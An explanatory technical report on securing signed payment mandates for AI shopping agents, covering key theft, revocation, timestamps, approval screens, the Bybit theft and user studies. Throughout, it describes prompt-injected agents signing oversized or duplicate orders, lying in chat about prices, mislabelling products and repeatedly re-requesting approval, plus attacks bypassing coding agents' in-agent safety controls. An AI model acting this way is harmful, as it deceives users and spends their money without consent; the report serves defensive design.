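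*Vouchsafe*, a design for checking identity and delegation offline, is also vulnerable to theft of its root keys, which verifiers trust directly. Stealing a root key is worse than stealing one further down because the thief can create entirely new paths of delegation (*Vouchsafe*, 2026). Until contrary evidence arrives, a verifier cannot tell the thief from the owner.

A stolen user key can also remain useful for a long time. The credential in AP2's rabbit sample is valid for 200 million seconds, or a little over six years, though a real issuer would presumably choose a shorter period.

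Stealing the merchant's key differs from stealing the other keys, because payment for an order forged in the merchant's name would normally still go to the merchant. The thief could do more harm by forging receipts, which might later serve as evidence that the merchant had accepted or refused an order.

### A stolen agent key over thirty days

Longer mandates make the agent's key more valuable to a thief. Suppose the user asks an agent to order lunch from one restaurant every day for 30 days, at no more than 25 dollars a day. Thirty days is the upper end of Mastercard's range for this kind of record. On day 2, after lunch has arrived, a thief copies the agent's private key and the open mandates from the agent's server. The thief needs both, because each closed mandate must contain the hash of an open one.

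AP2 defines no constraint on the delivery address, so the thief can try to have lunch sent somewhere else. The restaurant will catch this only if it does its own check.

If nobody checks for revoked keys, the thief can order on each of the remaining 28 days and spend up to $700 (28 × $25). Deleting the agent and changing every password would not stop these orders, because the restaurant and the payment firms would still have a valid signature from a key that the mandate names.

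Now suppose every verifier downloads a fresh list of revoked keys each hour. The user is travelling and doesn't notice the missing lunches until the afternoon of day 5. By then the thief has placed three orders, totalling up to $75. The user reports the theft, the key goes onto the list, and the verifiers refuse it within an hour. The thief has already used that day's order, so the hour's delay adds nothing to the loss from the three days before the user noticed.

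In general:

- *W* = min(*L*, *d* + *r*)
- largest loss = min(*B*, *c* × *n*(*W*))

Here *L* is the time left on the mandate when the key is stolen, *d* is the time until someone notices the theft and revokes the key, and *r* is the longest it can take verifiers to learn of the revocation. *W* is therefore how long the thief can use the key. The mandate allows at most *c* dollars per purchase, *n*(*W*) purchases in that time, and *B* dollars in total, if it sets a total.

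The daily limit prevents much of the potential loss in this example. AP2 also lets the user authorise repeat purchases "on demand", with no minimum time between them. With a cap of 25 dollars per order and a total budget of 700 dollars, a program that ordered once a minute would spend the whole budget in under half an hour. A revocation list updated hourly might not stop any of the orders, even if the user noticed the theft at once. The user needs a small budget, and payment firms that keep an accurate running total, to limit the loss from a fast thief.

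### Signing without stealing the key

Phones and servers can keep a private key in a chip that never releases it. Software sends the chip a hash, and the chip returns a signature. A thief can't copy the key and use it elsewhere, but an attacker who controls the agent can get signatures without copying the key. If the language model can call a signing function, an injected instruction can make it do so, and the chip will sign as it would for any other request.

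AP2's suggested remedy is to put deterministic code between the model and the key. The model can request a signature, but the code checks the closed mandate before using the key. If an injected instruction makes the model request a signature for the $390 collector's bundle, the code finds that the price exceeds the $200 cap and does not sign.

The credential provider should have refused the bundle anyway. The code is more useful for checks that no single verifier is well placed to make. It has access to both halves of the record, so it can compare the checkout total with the payment amount. It also receives every mandate the agent tries to sign. If the injected agent fills two carts with the same 199-dollar sneakers, each order is within the user's limits. But the code has a record of signing for one pair and has received no rejection, so it refuses to sign for another.

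As worded, AP2's rule against duplicate orders requires the "non-deterministic portion" of the shopping agent, meaning the language model, to avoid signing overlapping mandates. But a hijacked model would not follow this rule, so the deterministic code has to enforce it. AP2 does require that the model be unable to tamper with receipts, since otherwise it could make the code treat an order as rejected when the shop had accepted it.

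However, the code between the model and the key is only one suggested implementation. AP2 is stricter about the provider's key and requires the provider to ensure that the agent cannot reach it, or use it without going through the trusted surface.

The checking code must also run where the agent cannot change it. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes attacks in 2025 and 2026 on coding agents whose safety controls ran inside the agent. Crafted branch names in a code project leaked access tokens, and settings files in the project bypassed prompts asking whether to trust the project. A shopping agent that can run commands on its own server could have the same weakness.

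### The Agent Authenticator

Ganesan proposes adapting passkeys, the key pairs that let people log in to websites without a password. A passkey works only for the site it was created for, and the browser determines which site is requesting a signature. A fake bank page therefore gets no usable signature, even if it fools the user. But a passkey needs a human gesture each time, so an agent cannot use one on its own.

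The Agent Authenticator is a separate program that holds the agent's keys and runs outside the agent's control. It works with the runtime, the software that launches the agent and manages its network connections. The runtime reads the service's address from the live encrypted connection and includes it in the data to be signed, so the model can request an action but cannot choose the address. If an agent compromised by prompt injection contacts a counterfeit shop, it has no key for that shop.

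Registering an agent with a service takes four steps:

1. The service sends a one-time number.
2. The authenticator creates a key pair for that service alone and produces an attestation, which is signed evidence of how the hardware protects the key.
3. The user reads a plain-language version of the mandate, on a phone if that is convenient, and signs the mandate's hash with a passkey.
4. The service checks the attestation, the mandate and the user's signature, then stores the agent's public key.

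The user's own key signs the mandate, unlike in AP2's provider model. The service can revoke the agent's key without affecting the user's login. An agent's key on a laptop lasts until the mandate expires or someone revokes it, while one in the cloud lasts for one task.

Services would not have to understand every chip maker's attestation. The authenticator reduces the evidence to one of four levels:

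- Level 0: the key is in ordinary software.
- Level 1: the key is in the operating system's key store without separate hardware, or the agent relies only on a cloud provider's identity system.
- Level 2: the key is in dedicated hardware, but the rest of the machine is not isolated.
- Level 3: the hardware also isolates the agent's code and measures the software that runs it.

A service could then require level 2 and fresh human approval before an agent publishes software, for example.

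Each signature also includes a counter that must increase. If the agent's last signature was number 41, a thief with a copy of the key can sign number 42, and the service will accept it. When the real agent next signs, it also uses 42, and the service revokes the key because the counter has not increased. The theft is detected only when the real agent signs again, so if the agent works once a month, a thief could use the key for up to a month. Keys stored in hardware should be impossible to copy, so the counter mainly protects keys in weaker storage.

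Ganesan has not built a full authenticator and reports no measurements. Ganesan instead judges how the design would have handled five past incidents or groups of incidents, and expects that it would have blocked three and contained the other two. One of those three is the 2025 Nx attack, in which malicious software packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, partly by asking AI tools on those machines to search for secrets. If the keys had been in hardware, there would have been no credentials on disk to collect.

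That part of the argument is convincing, but malware could still request a signature from the authenticator. Ganesan addresses this by having the authenticator reject requests from any process outside the family of processes it launched. An agent that installs a malicious package may start the malware itself, which would seem to put the malware inside that family. The mandate's limits and the human approvals would then have to contain the damage. Ganesan acknowledges that the process check is a software control and that an attacker with administrator rights defeats it.

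The design also seems better suited to coding agents than to shopping agents. A coding agent uses a few services for months, so registering with each one is a small burden. A shopping agent that finds a new shop at night would have to wake the user to register with it.

Current practice is much weaker than any of this. Ganesan cites an analysis by Astrix Security of 5,205 servers for the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools. It found that 53 percent relied on static API keys or personal access tokens, while 8.5 percent used OAuth.

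### Enrolment and lost phones

Enrolment is the step in which someone records that a particular public key belongs to a particular user. A thief who can enrol as the user does not need to steal a key, because the issuer will vouch for the thief's own key. The specifications mostly leave enrolment to others. AP2 treats issuing user credentials as out of scope and points to an existing OpenID standard for it. Mastercard excludes key management, provisioning and enrolment with credential providers from Verifiable Intent, although the project's separate security document covers key management. AEGIS, a specification for signed records of what agents do, leaves key management and the detection of stolen keys to implementers, but acknowledges that a stolen signing key can produce valid-looking records.

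The password-manager company 1Password describes a design with two grades of enrolment. If an employer manages the computer, the employer's device-management system can help confirm which machine is enrolling. On a consumer's computer, the server can rely only on the user's logged-in session, so it grants narrower permissions and asks for confirmation more often. Someone buying sneakers would normally get the weaker grade. An attacker who had taken over the buyer's session could enrol their own key, and its signatures would look as valid as any others.

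Secure hardware also makes loss permanent, because a key that cannot leave the phone's chip is lost with the phone. The user has to enrol a new phone, and the issuer has to stop accepting the old one. According to the *Wallet Provider Test Matrix*, part of the technical documentation for Italy's digital wallet, the wallet provider can revoke one installation of the wallet at any time, after which that installation can no longer perform any function.

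A user who loses a phone keeps a synced passkey, because an online account, usually with a company such as Apple or Google, copies the key to the user's other devices. But a criminal who takes over the account may get the key too, and an issuer can no longer assume that each key is on only one device. Ganesan recommends device-bound passkeys, which stay on one device, for approving mandates. That seems right for payments, because a user who loses a phone can usually wait a day to authorise an agent again. The bank's recovery process then becomes the obvious target, because a criminal who persuades the help desk to enrol a new phone gets a valid key without needing the old one. AP2 mentions passkeys only as a possible basis for trust in the future.

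In the provider model, the user has no signing key to lose. If they lose their phone, they can log in on a new one and continue as before. But a thief who gets into the account may be able to approve mandates as the user, and the provider will sign them.

In both models, losing the phone does not stop an agent already at work. The open mandates name the agent's key, and the agent can keep buying until they expire. If the issuer revokes the old phone's credential, verifiers must decide whether a mandate the phone signed last week is still valid. A user who left the phone on a train would probably want the lunches to continue. If a thief had the phone unlocked for two days before the user noticed, the thief may have signed some of the mandates. AP2 does not set a rule for this case.

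### Replacing and revoking keys

Organisations replace keys on a schedule, called rotation, so that a key copied without anyone noticing eventually stops working. A provider that rotates "agent-provider-key-1" must get the new public key to every verifier before it signs anything with the matching private key. Verifiers must also keep the old public key, because they may need it months later to check an old mandate in a dispute. If each merchant registers keys by hand, some will be late, and their customers' agents will fail at checkout.

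The agent's key is harder to rotate because the open mandate contains it. Changing the key would invalidate the signature on the mandate, so the user would have to approve a new mandate. Using a new agent key for each task largely avoids this problem and means that a stolen key exposes only one task. The protocol in *Provable Authority* (2026) also uses a temporary session key, which a replaceable key in protected hardware authorises. The agent's credentials work only with the session key.

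Once a theft is discovered, rotation is too slow and the key needs to be revoked. Verifiers can learn of a revocation in two ways. A verifier can download a list of revoked keys from time to time, but it may accept a stolen key until the next download. Or it can check each purchase with a status service as it happens. This gives more current information, but the service may learn where the user shops, and whenever the service is down, the merchant has to either turn away sales or risk accepting a revoked key.

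The credential format that AP2 builds on requires neither check. In the format's overview (Terbu, 2025, *SD-JWT VC*), verifiers "optionally" look up a credential's status. AP2 has no procedure for revoking a mandate, and none of its four standard error codes is for a revoked key. A verifier would presumably report `invalid_credential`, which covers any mandate that fails verification.

AP2 recommends that the shopping agent give users a way to manage their active mandates. This helps users cancel orders they no longer want. It does not help after a theft, because deleting a mandate from the agent's storage leaves the thief's copy intact, and the cancellation has to reach the verifiers to stop that copy from being used.

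Somebody must also have the authority to revoke a key. *Vouchsafe* uses a "burn" statement, signed with the key being revoked, that permanently ends that key's authority. A thief can sign this statement too, which would cut off the owner but also end the thief's use of the key. The approach works less well for a lost phone, because an owner who no longer has the key cannot sign the statement and whoever finds the phone has no reason to. For consumers, revocation by an issuer or wallet provider is more practical, though it lets that company disable an honest user's key.

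Some designers prefer to make authority so brief that revocation hardly matters. An IETF Internet-Draft describes a token called SPT-Txn that is issued for each transaction, tied to one declared action, and expires within seconds. A thief who copies such a token has almost no time to use it. But a service must be online to issue a token for every action, and that service's keys become the ones to protect. If the user is asleep, the service must also use limits the user set earlier to decide whether the action is allowed, so short-lived tokens don't remove the need for an open mandate or something like it.

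### Signatures made before the theft

Revoking a stolen key stops new purchases but doesn't show who signed earlier ones. Suppose a thief steals a user's key on 10 March and the issuer revokes it on 15 March. In April, a merchant produces a mandate dated 2 March. The user may have signed it that day, or the thief may have signed it on 12 March and backdated it, since the signer supplies the date. The signature is valid either way. A dishonest user can exploit the same uncertainty by claiming that a thief signed a purchase the user now regrets.

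A trusted timestamp can settle the question. The holder of the mandate sends its hash to an independent service, which adds the current time and signs the pair:

- timestamp = Sign(*sk*ₜ, (H(mandate), time))

Here *sk*ₜ is the private key of the timestamp service, which sees only the mandate's hash. If the timestamp gives 2 March, the mandate existed on that day, and a thief who got the mandate's signing key on 10 March cannot have made it. The holder must get the timestamp when the mandate is new, because a timestamp from April would not show that the mandate existed before the theft.

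According to *Security*, the documentation of a small delegation protocol, a clean check means that no revocation had taken effect before the agent signed. This guarantee depends on anchoring to outside timestamps. Without an anchor, a thief could evade a revocation by backdating the action.

AP2 has no timestamp service, but its receipts can partly replace one, because each has a date and hashes link it back to the mandates. A payment processor's receipt dated 2 March is therefore evidence that both payment mandates existed by then. The merchant's receipt is similar evidence for the checkout mandates, although the merchant chooses the date on it and may be a party to the dispute. The processor usually has less at stake, unless it and the merchant are the same company. An open mandate that nobody has used yet has no receipt.

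Ganesan's design produces stronger evidence of dates. The authenticator records every action it signs or refuses, and each entry contains a hash of the one before, so nobody can change an old entry without breaking the chain. Every signature that a service receives includes the latest hash, which gives the service independent evidence of the history up to that point. The authenticator also periodically registers the latest hash with an outside transparency service, so that later deletion can be detected. A separate key signs the entries and changes at regular intervals, in a way meant to prevent someone who steals the current key from forging entries for earlier periods. An administrator can still switch the authenticator off, but this leaves a visible gap in the record.

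A timestamp shows when a mandate existed, but it doesn't show when the key was stolen. Suppose the issuer revoked a key on 15 March, and the user can only guess that the theft happened on the 10th. A mandate timestamped 2 March is probably safe, and verifiers should refuse one that first appears on 20 March. The signature and timestamp on a mandate from 12 March may both be valid, but the parties will still need other evidence, such as the delivery address, to work out who signed it.

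## What the user sees when approving

An approval can go wrong even if nobody has stolen a key and the right person is holding the phone. If software displays a price of 150 dollars and obtains a signature on a price of 1,500, the signature is genuine, but the user never agreed to the higher price.

### From the agent's draft to the signature

Approval in AP2 takes four steps:

1. The shopping agent drafts the mandate.
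2. The trusted surface displays it.
3. The user authenticates, for instance with a fingerprint, and consents.
4. The trusted surface signs the mandate, or has it signed, and passes it back to the agent.

The agent took part in the conversation, so it writes the draft. The trusted surface handles the rest because AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker.

AP2 therefore bans language models from the trusted surface. Deterministic code, which always gives the same output for the same input, must handle the surface's messages and do all its processing. A model that explained mandates in friendly language could be manipulated, because a mandate can contain text that a merchant wrote, such as a product title. A malicious title could instruct the model to describe a 1,500-dollar purchase as a 150-dollar one. Even without an attack, a model might describe the same mandate differently from one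 day to the next, so engineers could not test the screen once and then rely on it.

The surface can be a digital wallet, a bank's app, a browser or the phone's operating system, but AP2 also allows it to be "a deterministic part of the Shopping Agent application". In that case, one company builds both the chat window and the approval screen. The ban on models then protects the user from a hijacked model, but not from a dishonest provider or someone who has altered the provider's app.

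The agent can also mislead the user before the approval screen appears. For example, a prompt-injected agent might write that the next screen will show 1,500 dollars because the price includes a refundable deposit. The surface then displays the correct price, and the user approves it, believing they will get the deposit back. No rule about the surface can prevent this, because the agent tells the lie in the chat.

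According to AP2, if the user is present to approve the final price, the merchant and the trusted surface can often communicate directly, as in ordinary online shopping. This takes the agent out of the approval. It does not work for an open mandate, because the merchant has no checkout to send yet.

### What you see is what you sign

"What you see is what you sign" is an old requirement in digital signature design. Payment regulation has a narrower version called dynamic linking, which ties the payer's authentication to the details of one payment, such as the amount and the payee, so that the payer explicitly consents to them.

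The simplest way to meet the requirement is to build the screen from the mandate itself. With *m* for the mandate and Render for a fixed piece of code that turns data into a screen:

- screen = Render(*m*)
- signature = Sign(*sk*, H(*m*))

AP2's sample wallet request, for the rabbit purchase, works differently. It contains one object with text for the confirmation screen and another with the mandates for the wallet to sign:

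| | Display text | Mandates |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | "USD 150.00" | 15000, in cents |
| Merchant | name | name, identifier and website |
| Goods | one adult Holland Lop rabbit at 150.00 | the merchant's signed checkout and its hash |
| Card | none | card ending in 4444 |

If *d* is the display text, a wallet that follows this request literally computes:

- screen = Render(*d*)
- signature = Sign(*sk*, H(*m*))

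The agent writes both *d* and *m*. They agree in the sample, since 15000 cents is 150 dollars. But an injected agent could leave the display text alone and attach a checkout for ten rabbits at 1,500 dollars. The merchant would have signed that checkout, the hashes would match, and the user's key would sign the mandates. The screen would be the user's only protection, because a user who approves a final price doesn't sign an open mandate, so no spending cap would stop the purchase.

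Two provisions in AP2 come close to forbidding this. The first requires the trusted surface to display the content of the mandates, so a wallet that displays only the agent's text arguably violates it. The second defines a non-agentic role as one whose code verifies the "authenticity and correctness" of its communications, which a strict reader could take to include comparing the two objects. However, AP2 also says that the display text defines the confirmation screen, and it has no rule of its own for comparing that text with the mandates or refusing if they differ. Wallet makers or the OpenID standard that carries the request may add such a check.

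To make the comparison, the wallet has to know how many decimal places each currency uses, because 15000 means 150 dollars but 15,000 yen. To check the rabbits, it must also read the merchant's checkout, whose format AP2 leaves to the shopping protocol. A wallet that can do all this doesn't need the agent's text and would do better to build the screen from the mandates. A short addition to the specification could require this.

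If the two objects differ, it is unclear who should bear the loss. When the user's wallet signs, blame could fall on the credential's issuer, which vouched for the wallet, the agent, which wrote the false text, or the wallet maker, whose code displayed it. Blame is easier to assign when the agent provider signs, because one company drafted, displayed and signed the mandate. AP2 leaves liability to the payment networks in either case.

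The mismatch would also be hard to prove, because the merchant never receives the display text. AP2 describes verified mandates and receipts as evidence of "what the user, and each role saw", but a mandate is evidence only of what a key signed. The display text in the sample names a hash algorithm, which suggests that the wallet's signature may also cover a hash of that text. If it does, someone who had kept the text could later show that it did not match the mandates.

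Open mandates allow a subtler deception that works even when the screen shows exactly what the key signs. A person will probably check the sneaker's title rather than its product code, but the merchant's program checks only the code. The agent writes both, and the merchant has signed nothing yet. A prompt-injected agent could put the title "SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold" beside the code for a different 190-dollar shoe, then buy that shoe within the mandate's limits.

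Even the honest sample has a problem of this kind. A screen that displayed only the title in the open mandate would leave out women's size 9, which appears only in the code, `supershoe_limited_edition_gold_sneaker_womens_9_0`. The surface could solve both problems by looking up the code in the merchant's catalogue and displaying the merchant's own description, but AP2 does not require this. The surface also has to convert the expiry time, which the mandate gives as 1777345957 seconds since the start of 1970, into a readable date and time, 03:12 UTC on 28 April 2026.

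### When a passkey signs a hash

Passkeys make the gap between screen and signature wider. When a person logs in with a passkey, the website sends a fresh random value, called a challenge, and the passkey signs it. In the Agent Authenticator design, Ganesan replaces the random value with the hash of the mandate:

- challenge = H(*m*)

This lets people approve mandates with the passkeys they already have. But the hardware or software that holds the passkey receives only the hash and cannot recover the mandate from it. It can confirm that somebody was present and that a fingerprint or PIN matched, but it can't display the spending limit. Displaying the SHA-256 hash wouldn't help, because a person can't tell from its 64 hexadecimal characters whether the limit is 200 dollars or 2,000.

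The user therefore relies on the software that displays the mandate and computes the hash, whether that is a browser, an app or the separate authenticator program in Ganesan's design. Passkeys protect against counterfeit websites, but not against a genuine website that displays one mandate and requests a signature on another.

Approving on a phone helps only if the phone receives the full request. For high-risk actions, Ganesan's authenticator sends a summary to the user's device, and the passkey signs the hash of the full request. A phone that received only the summary and the hash could not check that they matched. It would have to compute the hash and generate the summary from the full request itself. Ganesan does not specify whether the phone does this or receives only the summary and the hash.

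### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about 1.5 billion dollars in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea in *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025). Bybit's authorised signers approved the transaction with valid signatures, so the thieves didn't need to steal their keys.

Bybit kept the funds in a wallet controlled by a program on the Ethereum blockchain, and at least three people had to sign before any money could move. They used a web interface made by another company, Safe{Wallet}. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, explain how the attackers compromised a Safe{Wallet} developer's computer and altered the interface's code. The page worked normally for everyone else. When a Bybit signer approved a transaction from the targeted wallet, the altered code did the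 following:

1. It saved a copy of the real transaction.
2. It put the attackers' transaction in its place and sent that to the signer's own wallet for signing.
3. It restored the real transaction on the page and attached the signature it had just obtained.

The attackers' transaction looked routine. It called a function named `transfer`, with an amount of zero, in a program the attackers had written. Despite its name, the function transferred nothing and instead overwrote the address of the code that Bybit's wallet ran. The attackers' replacement code then let them empty the wallet.

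Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, was the last to sign. According to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, he said that all the signers saw the correct address in the interface. But the signers also had hardware wallets, small devices that hold a key and have their own screen. The wallets received the attackers' transaction, as BlockSec's *#2 Bybit Incident* (2026) explains, so their screens could in principle have exposed the fraud.

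Rivas and colleagues reconstructed what such a screen would display. Some devices can't interpret this kind of message and prompt the user to sign it without showing its contents. Others list its fields, where a careful signer might have noticed an unfamiliar address. The most important change was in the operation code, which was 1 instead of the 0 used for an ordinary transfer. But Bybit had made a legitimate transaction with the same code five weeks earlier. The data field could have distinguished the two, but it was a long string of hexadecimal characters.

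The altered Safe{Wallet} page misled signers without using a language model, so AP2's ban on models would not have prevented this attack. Requiring three signatures added little protection because every signer relied on the same page. Sikder (2025) reports in *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* that the malicious code was gone from Safe{Wallet}'s storage two minutes after the attack, and that investigators confirmed its presence from a copy in a browser cache. Someone disputing a $1,500 order is unlikely to have such forensic help.

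Rivas and colleagues infer that Safe{Wallet}'s server accepted the real transaction with a signature that did not match it. The server now runs a simple check that rejects such mismatches. AP2's wallet request needs a similar check that the display text matches the mandates. The server's check would probably not have been enough at Bybit, because the attackers controlled the page and could have altered what the other signers saw.

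Mandates do have an advantage over Bybit's wallet. Rivas and colleagues criticise Bybit for using a wallet program that could run arbitrary code, when one limited to ordinary transfers would have produced messages people could read. A payment mandate is already limited in this way. Its payee, amount and card fit on a few lines, and none of its fields can replace the wallet's code. Card payments are also easier to reverse than cryptocurrency transfers. But a popular shopping app may have millions of users, and an attacker who altered its approval screen could take a small amount from each of them.

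### What people notice when they sign

An accurate screen helps only if people read and understand it. The closest evidence comes from cryptocurrency wallets, whose users regularly approve structured requests from software they do not control. In *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, Qin and Duan (2026) studied these approvals in three steps.

They first surveyed 50 people, most of them experienced users. When approving a request, 78 percent checked the amount and 71 percent the recipient's address, but few looked at the expiry time. Participants rated expiry times easier to understand than spending limits or function names, so confusion was apparently not the reason. Skipping this check is worrying for an agent's mandate, because the expiry time determines whether the agent can spend for an hour or a month. 64 percent of participants mainly trusted familiar interfaces or brands, while 32 percent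 relied on the contract data.

Qin and Duan then asked 30 people whether they would sign eight simulated requests. Forty percent would have signed a phishing request, but only 23 percent would have signed an ordinary transfer between blockchains. Participants were almost as willing to grant unlimited spending (40 percent) as limited spending (43 percent).

In the main experiment, Qin and Duan randomly assigned 128 wallet users to one of two screens. One was a copy of a standard wallet's approval screen. The other added a panel with a plain-language summary and a coloured risk label. These are the shares who signed each request:

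| Request | Risk | Standard screen | With summary and label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log in to a marketplace | low | 61.5% | 86.3% |
| Create a digital collectible | low | 57.7% | 92.2% |
| Vote in an online organisation | medium | 69.2% | 66.7% |
| Swap tokens or move them between blockchains | medium | 73.1% | 51.0% |
| Allow unlimited spending | high | 36.5% | 9.8% |
| Phishing request | high | 32.7% | 17.7% |

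With the panel, participants also approved harmless requests more often, so it did more than frighten them. Without it, they judged their own understanding poorly. Their average confidence was between 3.8 and 4.0 out of 5 for every request, including the two dangerous ones that about a third of them signed.

These numbers need some caution because Qin and Duan report 64 people in each group, but no whole number of people out of 64 gives 36.5 percent. The percentages fit groups of 52 and 51, which add up to the 103 people in one of the paper's statistical tests. With groups of that size, the result for unlimited spending (19 of 52 against 5 of 51) is very unlikely to be due to chance. The phishing result (17 of 52 against 9 of 51) is weaker because, by a standard test, a difference that large would occur about 8 percent of the time even if the panel had no effect.

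The summary's effect is also hard to separate from the label's. Participants mentioned the risk labels more often than anything else, so some may have followed the colour without reading the text. A shopping mandate would rarely get a red label, because a program can recognise a known danger such as unlimited spending, but a mandate for the wrong pair of shoes looks like any other. The participants also had no money at stake, and two-thirds had a background in information technology.

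### Approval fatigue

Participants in the experiment judged six requests in about 16 minutes, with no other task. Someone with a busy agent might see that many in a morning while doing other work. If nearly all the requests are legitimate, approving without reading saves time and almost never causes trouble, so people learn to do it. Ganesan acknowledges that extra approvals can cause this kind of fatigue, and that user studies are needed to learn whether people review the prompts carefully.

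A hijacked agent can also simply ask again. If *p* is the chance that a user approves a bad request, the chance of at least one approval in *n* attempts is:

- 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 9.8 percent chance of success, the rate Qin and Duan measured for the better screen, at least one of ten attempts succeeds 64 percent of the time. With the standard screen's 36.5 percent, the figure is 99 percent. These figures hold only if each decision is independent, which real decisions are not. Some users would get suspicious after the second attempt and remove the agent, while others would give in to make the requests stop. AP2 sets no limit on how often an agent may ask, though a trusted surface could impose one.

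Open mandates reduce the number of approval requests, since the user in the sneaker example approves once and leaves. But AP2 lets a merchant bring the user back if the request is too vague to fulfil, and lets any party to the payment demand an extra check, such as the confirmation step that card issuers already use online. Ganesan's design requires fresh approval only for actions that the mandate lists as needing it.

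Fewer approvals also means that each one covers more. One fingerprint approves the daily lunches at up to 25 dollars each for 30 days, or up to 750 dollars in total. A user who sees "$25" may not work out the total, so the screen should display it alongside the daily limit. AP2 requires the surface to display what the mandate contains, but the mandate contains a total only if the agent included an overall budget.

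### A summary on a second device

Defenders of signed mandates can reply that a short, structured summary on a separate device is still much better than a chat log. In a chat, the important figure may be anywhere in several pages of text, and an injected agent can write anything. Deterministic code writes the structured summary and puts the same fields in the same place every time. If the summary appears on another device, malware on the user's laptop cannot change it. Rivas and colleagues make this last point about hardware wallets, which they think can help even when attackers fully control the signer's computer, if the wallet can display the message in readable form.

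This reply seems right about security, but the evidence for it is indirect. Qin and Duan's experiment supports showing plain summaries instead of raw data, but their panel appeared on the same screen as the request, and they did not test a chat log. Bybit's signers had separate devices and still approved the theft, probably because any data those devices displayed was hard to read. A second device therefore has to receive the full mandate and put it into plain words itself. Payment mandates are simple enough for a phone to do this well.

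Many people will shop on the phone that holds their wallet, so the agent's app and the approval screen will share one display. The user depends on the phone's operating system to keep the two separate. An expensive purchase might justify confirming on a second device, but few people would use one to approve a $12 lunch.

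## Turning a request into limits a machine can check

The user types a request in ordinary language, and the agent's language model turns it into constraints. Even a careful user with an accurate screen can approve only the constraints shown, and the signature covers only those. AP2 requires the agent to restate its interpretation of the request to the user, but AP2 mandates have no field for the original request. Suppose the user asks for two concert tickets for no more than 1,000 dollars, and the model applies the limit to each ticket instead of the total. The signed record then permits a payment of 2,000 dollars and contains nothing that reveals the mistake.

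### Two ways to miss what the user wanted

The intent gap, the difference between what a user wanted and what the signed record permits, has two parts. Let *W* be the set of purchases the user would be happy with, and *P* the set of purchases that pass the constraints:

- wrongly permitted = *P* \ *W* (purchases that pass every test but that the user does not want)
- wrongly forbidden = *W* \ *P* (purchases that the user wants but that fail a test)

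A verifier can check only whether a purchase is in *P*. Only the user has access to *W*, and even they may not know all of it until the parcel arrives.

Tighter constraints usually prevent more unwanted purchases but also block more that the user would have wanted. The blocked purchases are easier to overlook. A user will notice when the wrong shoes arrive, but an agent that finds the right pair for 203 dollars, just over its limit, may report only that it found nothing.

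### The limits AP2 and Verifiable Intent offer

AP2 defines ten types of constraint:

| Constraint | Half of the record | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed merchants | checkout | the shop is on the list |
| Line items | checkout | the cart matches the user's shopping list |
| Allowed payees | payment | the firm receiving the money is on the list |
| Allowed payment instruments | payment | the card or account is on the list |
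| Allowed payment initiation providers | payment | the firm that starts the payment is on the list |
| Amount range | payment | the amount is between a minimum and a maximum, in the right currency |
| Execution date | payment | the payment date falls within a set period |
| Agent recurrence | payment | enough time has passed since the last payment, and the agent has not used up its number of payments |
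| Budget | payment | this payment and all earlier ones stay within a total |
| Reference | payment | the payment belongs to a particular open checkout mandate |

All of these tests compare numbers, dates or identifiers, and none covers quality, return terms or delivery. The execution date limits when the payment happens, not when the parcel arrives, so a user who wants a present by Friday cannot use it to require delivery by then.

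Even the simple tests can be interpreted in different ways. A daily recurrence requires payments to be "sufficiently separated in time", which could mean 24 hours apart or one per calendar day. If the agent orders lunch at 12:30 on Monday and at 12:15 on Tuesday, a verifier that requires 24 hours will refuse the second payment. The budget constraint, like the payment cap, leaves room to confuse dollars with cents. It has no stated unit, and its example, 1000.00, is presumably in dollars, so a model that wrote a 700-dollar lunch budget in cents could authorise 70,000 dollars.

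Anyone can add a constraint to AP2 by giving it a unique name, a data format and a rule for evaluating it. A verifier that doesn't recognise a constraint must treat it as failed. This is safer than ignoring the constraint, which would drop a limit the user had approved, but it means a mandate with unusual limits will work in fewer shops.

AP2 also requires verifiers to evaluate constraints in deterministic code, so a constraint cannot depend on a language model's judgment of whether a gift is nice. Such a test would be more flexible, but a dishonest merchant could manipulate the result through the product description.

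Verifiable Intent enforces less of what the user asks for. Mastercard lets users limit the line items, and the signature covers them, but the product name, brand, colour and size are informational and not enforced. In its tennis example, a program can check the shop and the 300-dollar limit, but it might not stop the agent from buying tennis shoes instead of a racket and balls.

AP2 can enforce the colour and size of the sneakers because the shop's product code includes them. If a shop used one code for the shoe and recorded the size separately, AP2's test couldn't distinguish a women's 9 from a women's 6 either.

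### Matching a cart to a shopping list

The line-items test is more complicated than the others because users may accept alternatives. In AP2's example, the shopping list has two entries, one for a pair of shoes in red or blue and one for a particular pair of socks. The cart must contain one item for each entry and nothing else.

AP2 suggests treating this as a maximum-flow problem, a standard problem in computer science about how much can pass through a network whose connections have limited capacity. The program builds the network in three steps:

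1. It connects a source to each entry on the list, with a capacity equal to the quantity the user wants.
2. It connects each entry to every cart item that the entry accepts, with unlimited capacity.
3. It connects each cart item to a sink, with a capacity equal to the quantity in the cart.

Each unit of flow from source to sink matches one item in the cart to one entry on the list. The cart passes if:

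- maximum flow = total quantity on the list = total quantity in the cart

| Cart | Quantity on list | Quantity in cart | Maximum flow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red shoes, socks | 2 | 2 | 2 | pass |
| red shoes, blue shoes | 2 | 2 | 1 | fail |
| red shoes | 2 | 1 | 1 | fail |
| red shoes, socks, shoelaces | 2 | 3 | 2 | fail |

The cart with red and blue shoes fails because both pairs can match only the shoe entry, which has a capacity of one.

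A program that matched items to entries in order could reject a valid cart when entries overlap. Suppose the user wants one pair in red or blue, and a second pair that must be red. The cart contains one pair of each colour. If the program assigns the red pair to the first entry, only the blue pair is left for the entry that requires red. A maximum-flow algorithm finds the assignment that works.

The flow test conflicts with AP2's description of the list of acceptable items, which requires "one and only one" of them to be in the checkout. If an entry accepts red or blue and asks for two pairs, one red pair and one blue pair give a flow of two and pass the test, but a program written from the description would reject them.

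The test also applies to one checkout at a time. If one shop has the shoes and another has the socks, the agent cannot split the list between them, so the user has to approve two sets of mandates.

### Sneakers, concert tickets and a gift

Nearly everything in the sneaker request is checkable, because the mandates fix the product code, quantity, shop, highest price and deadline.

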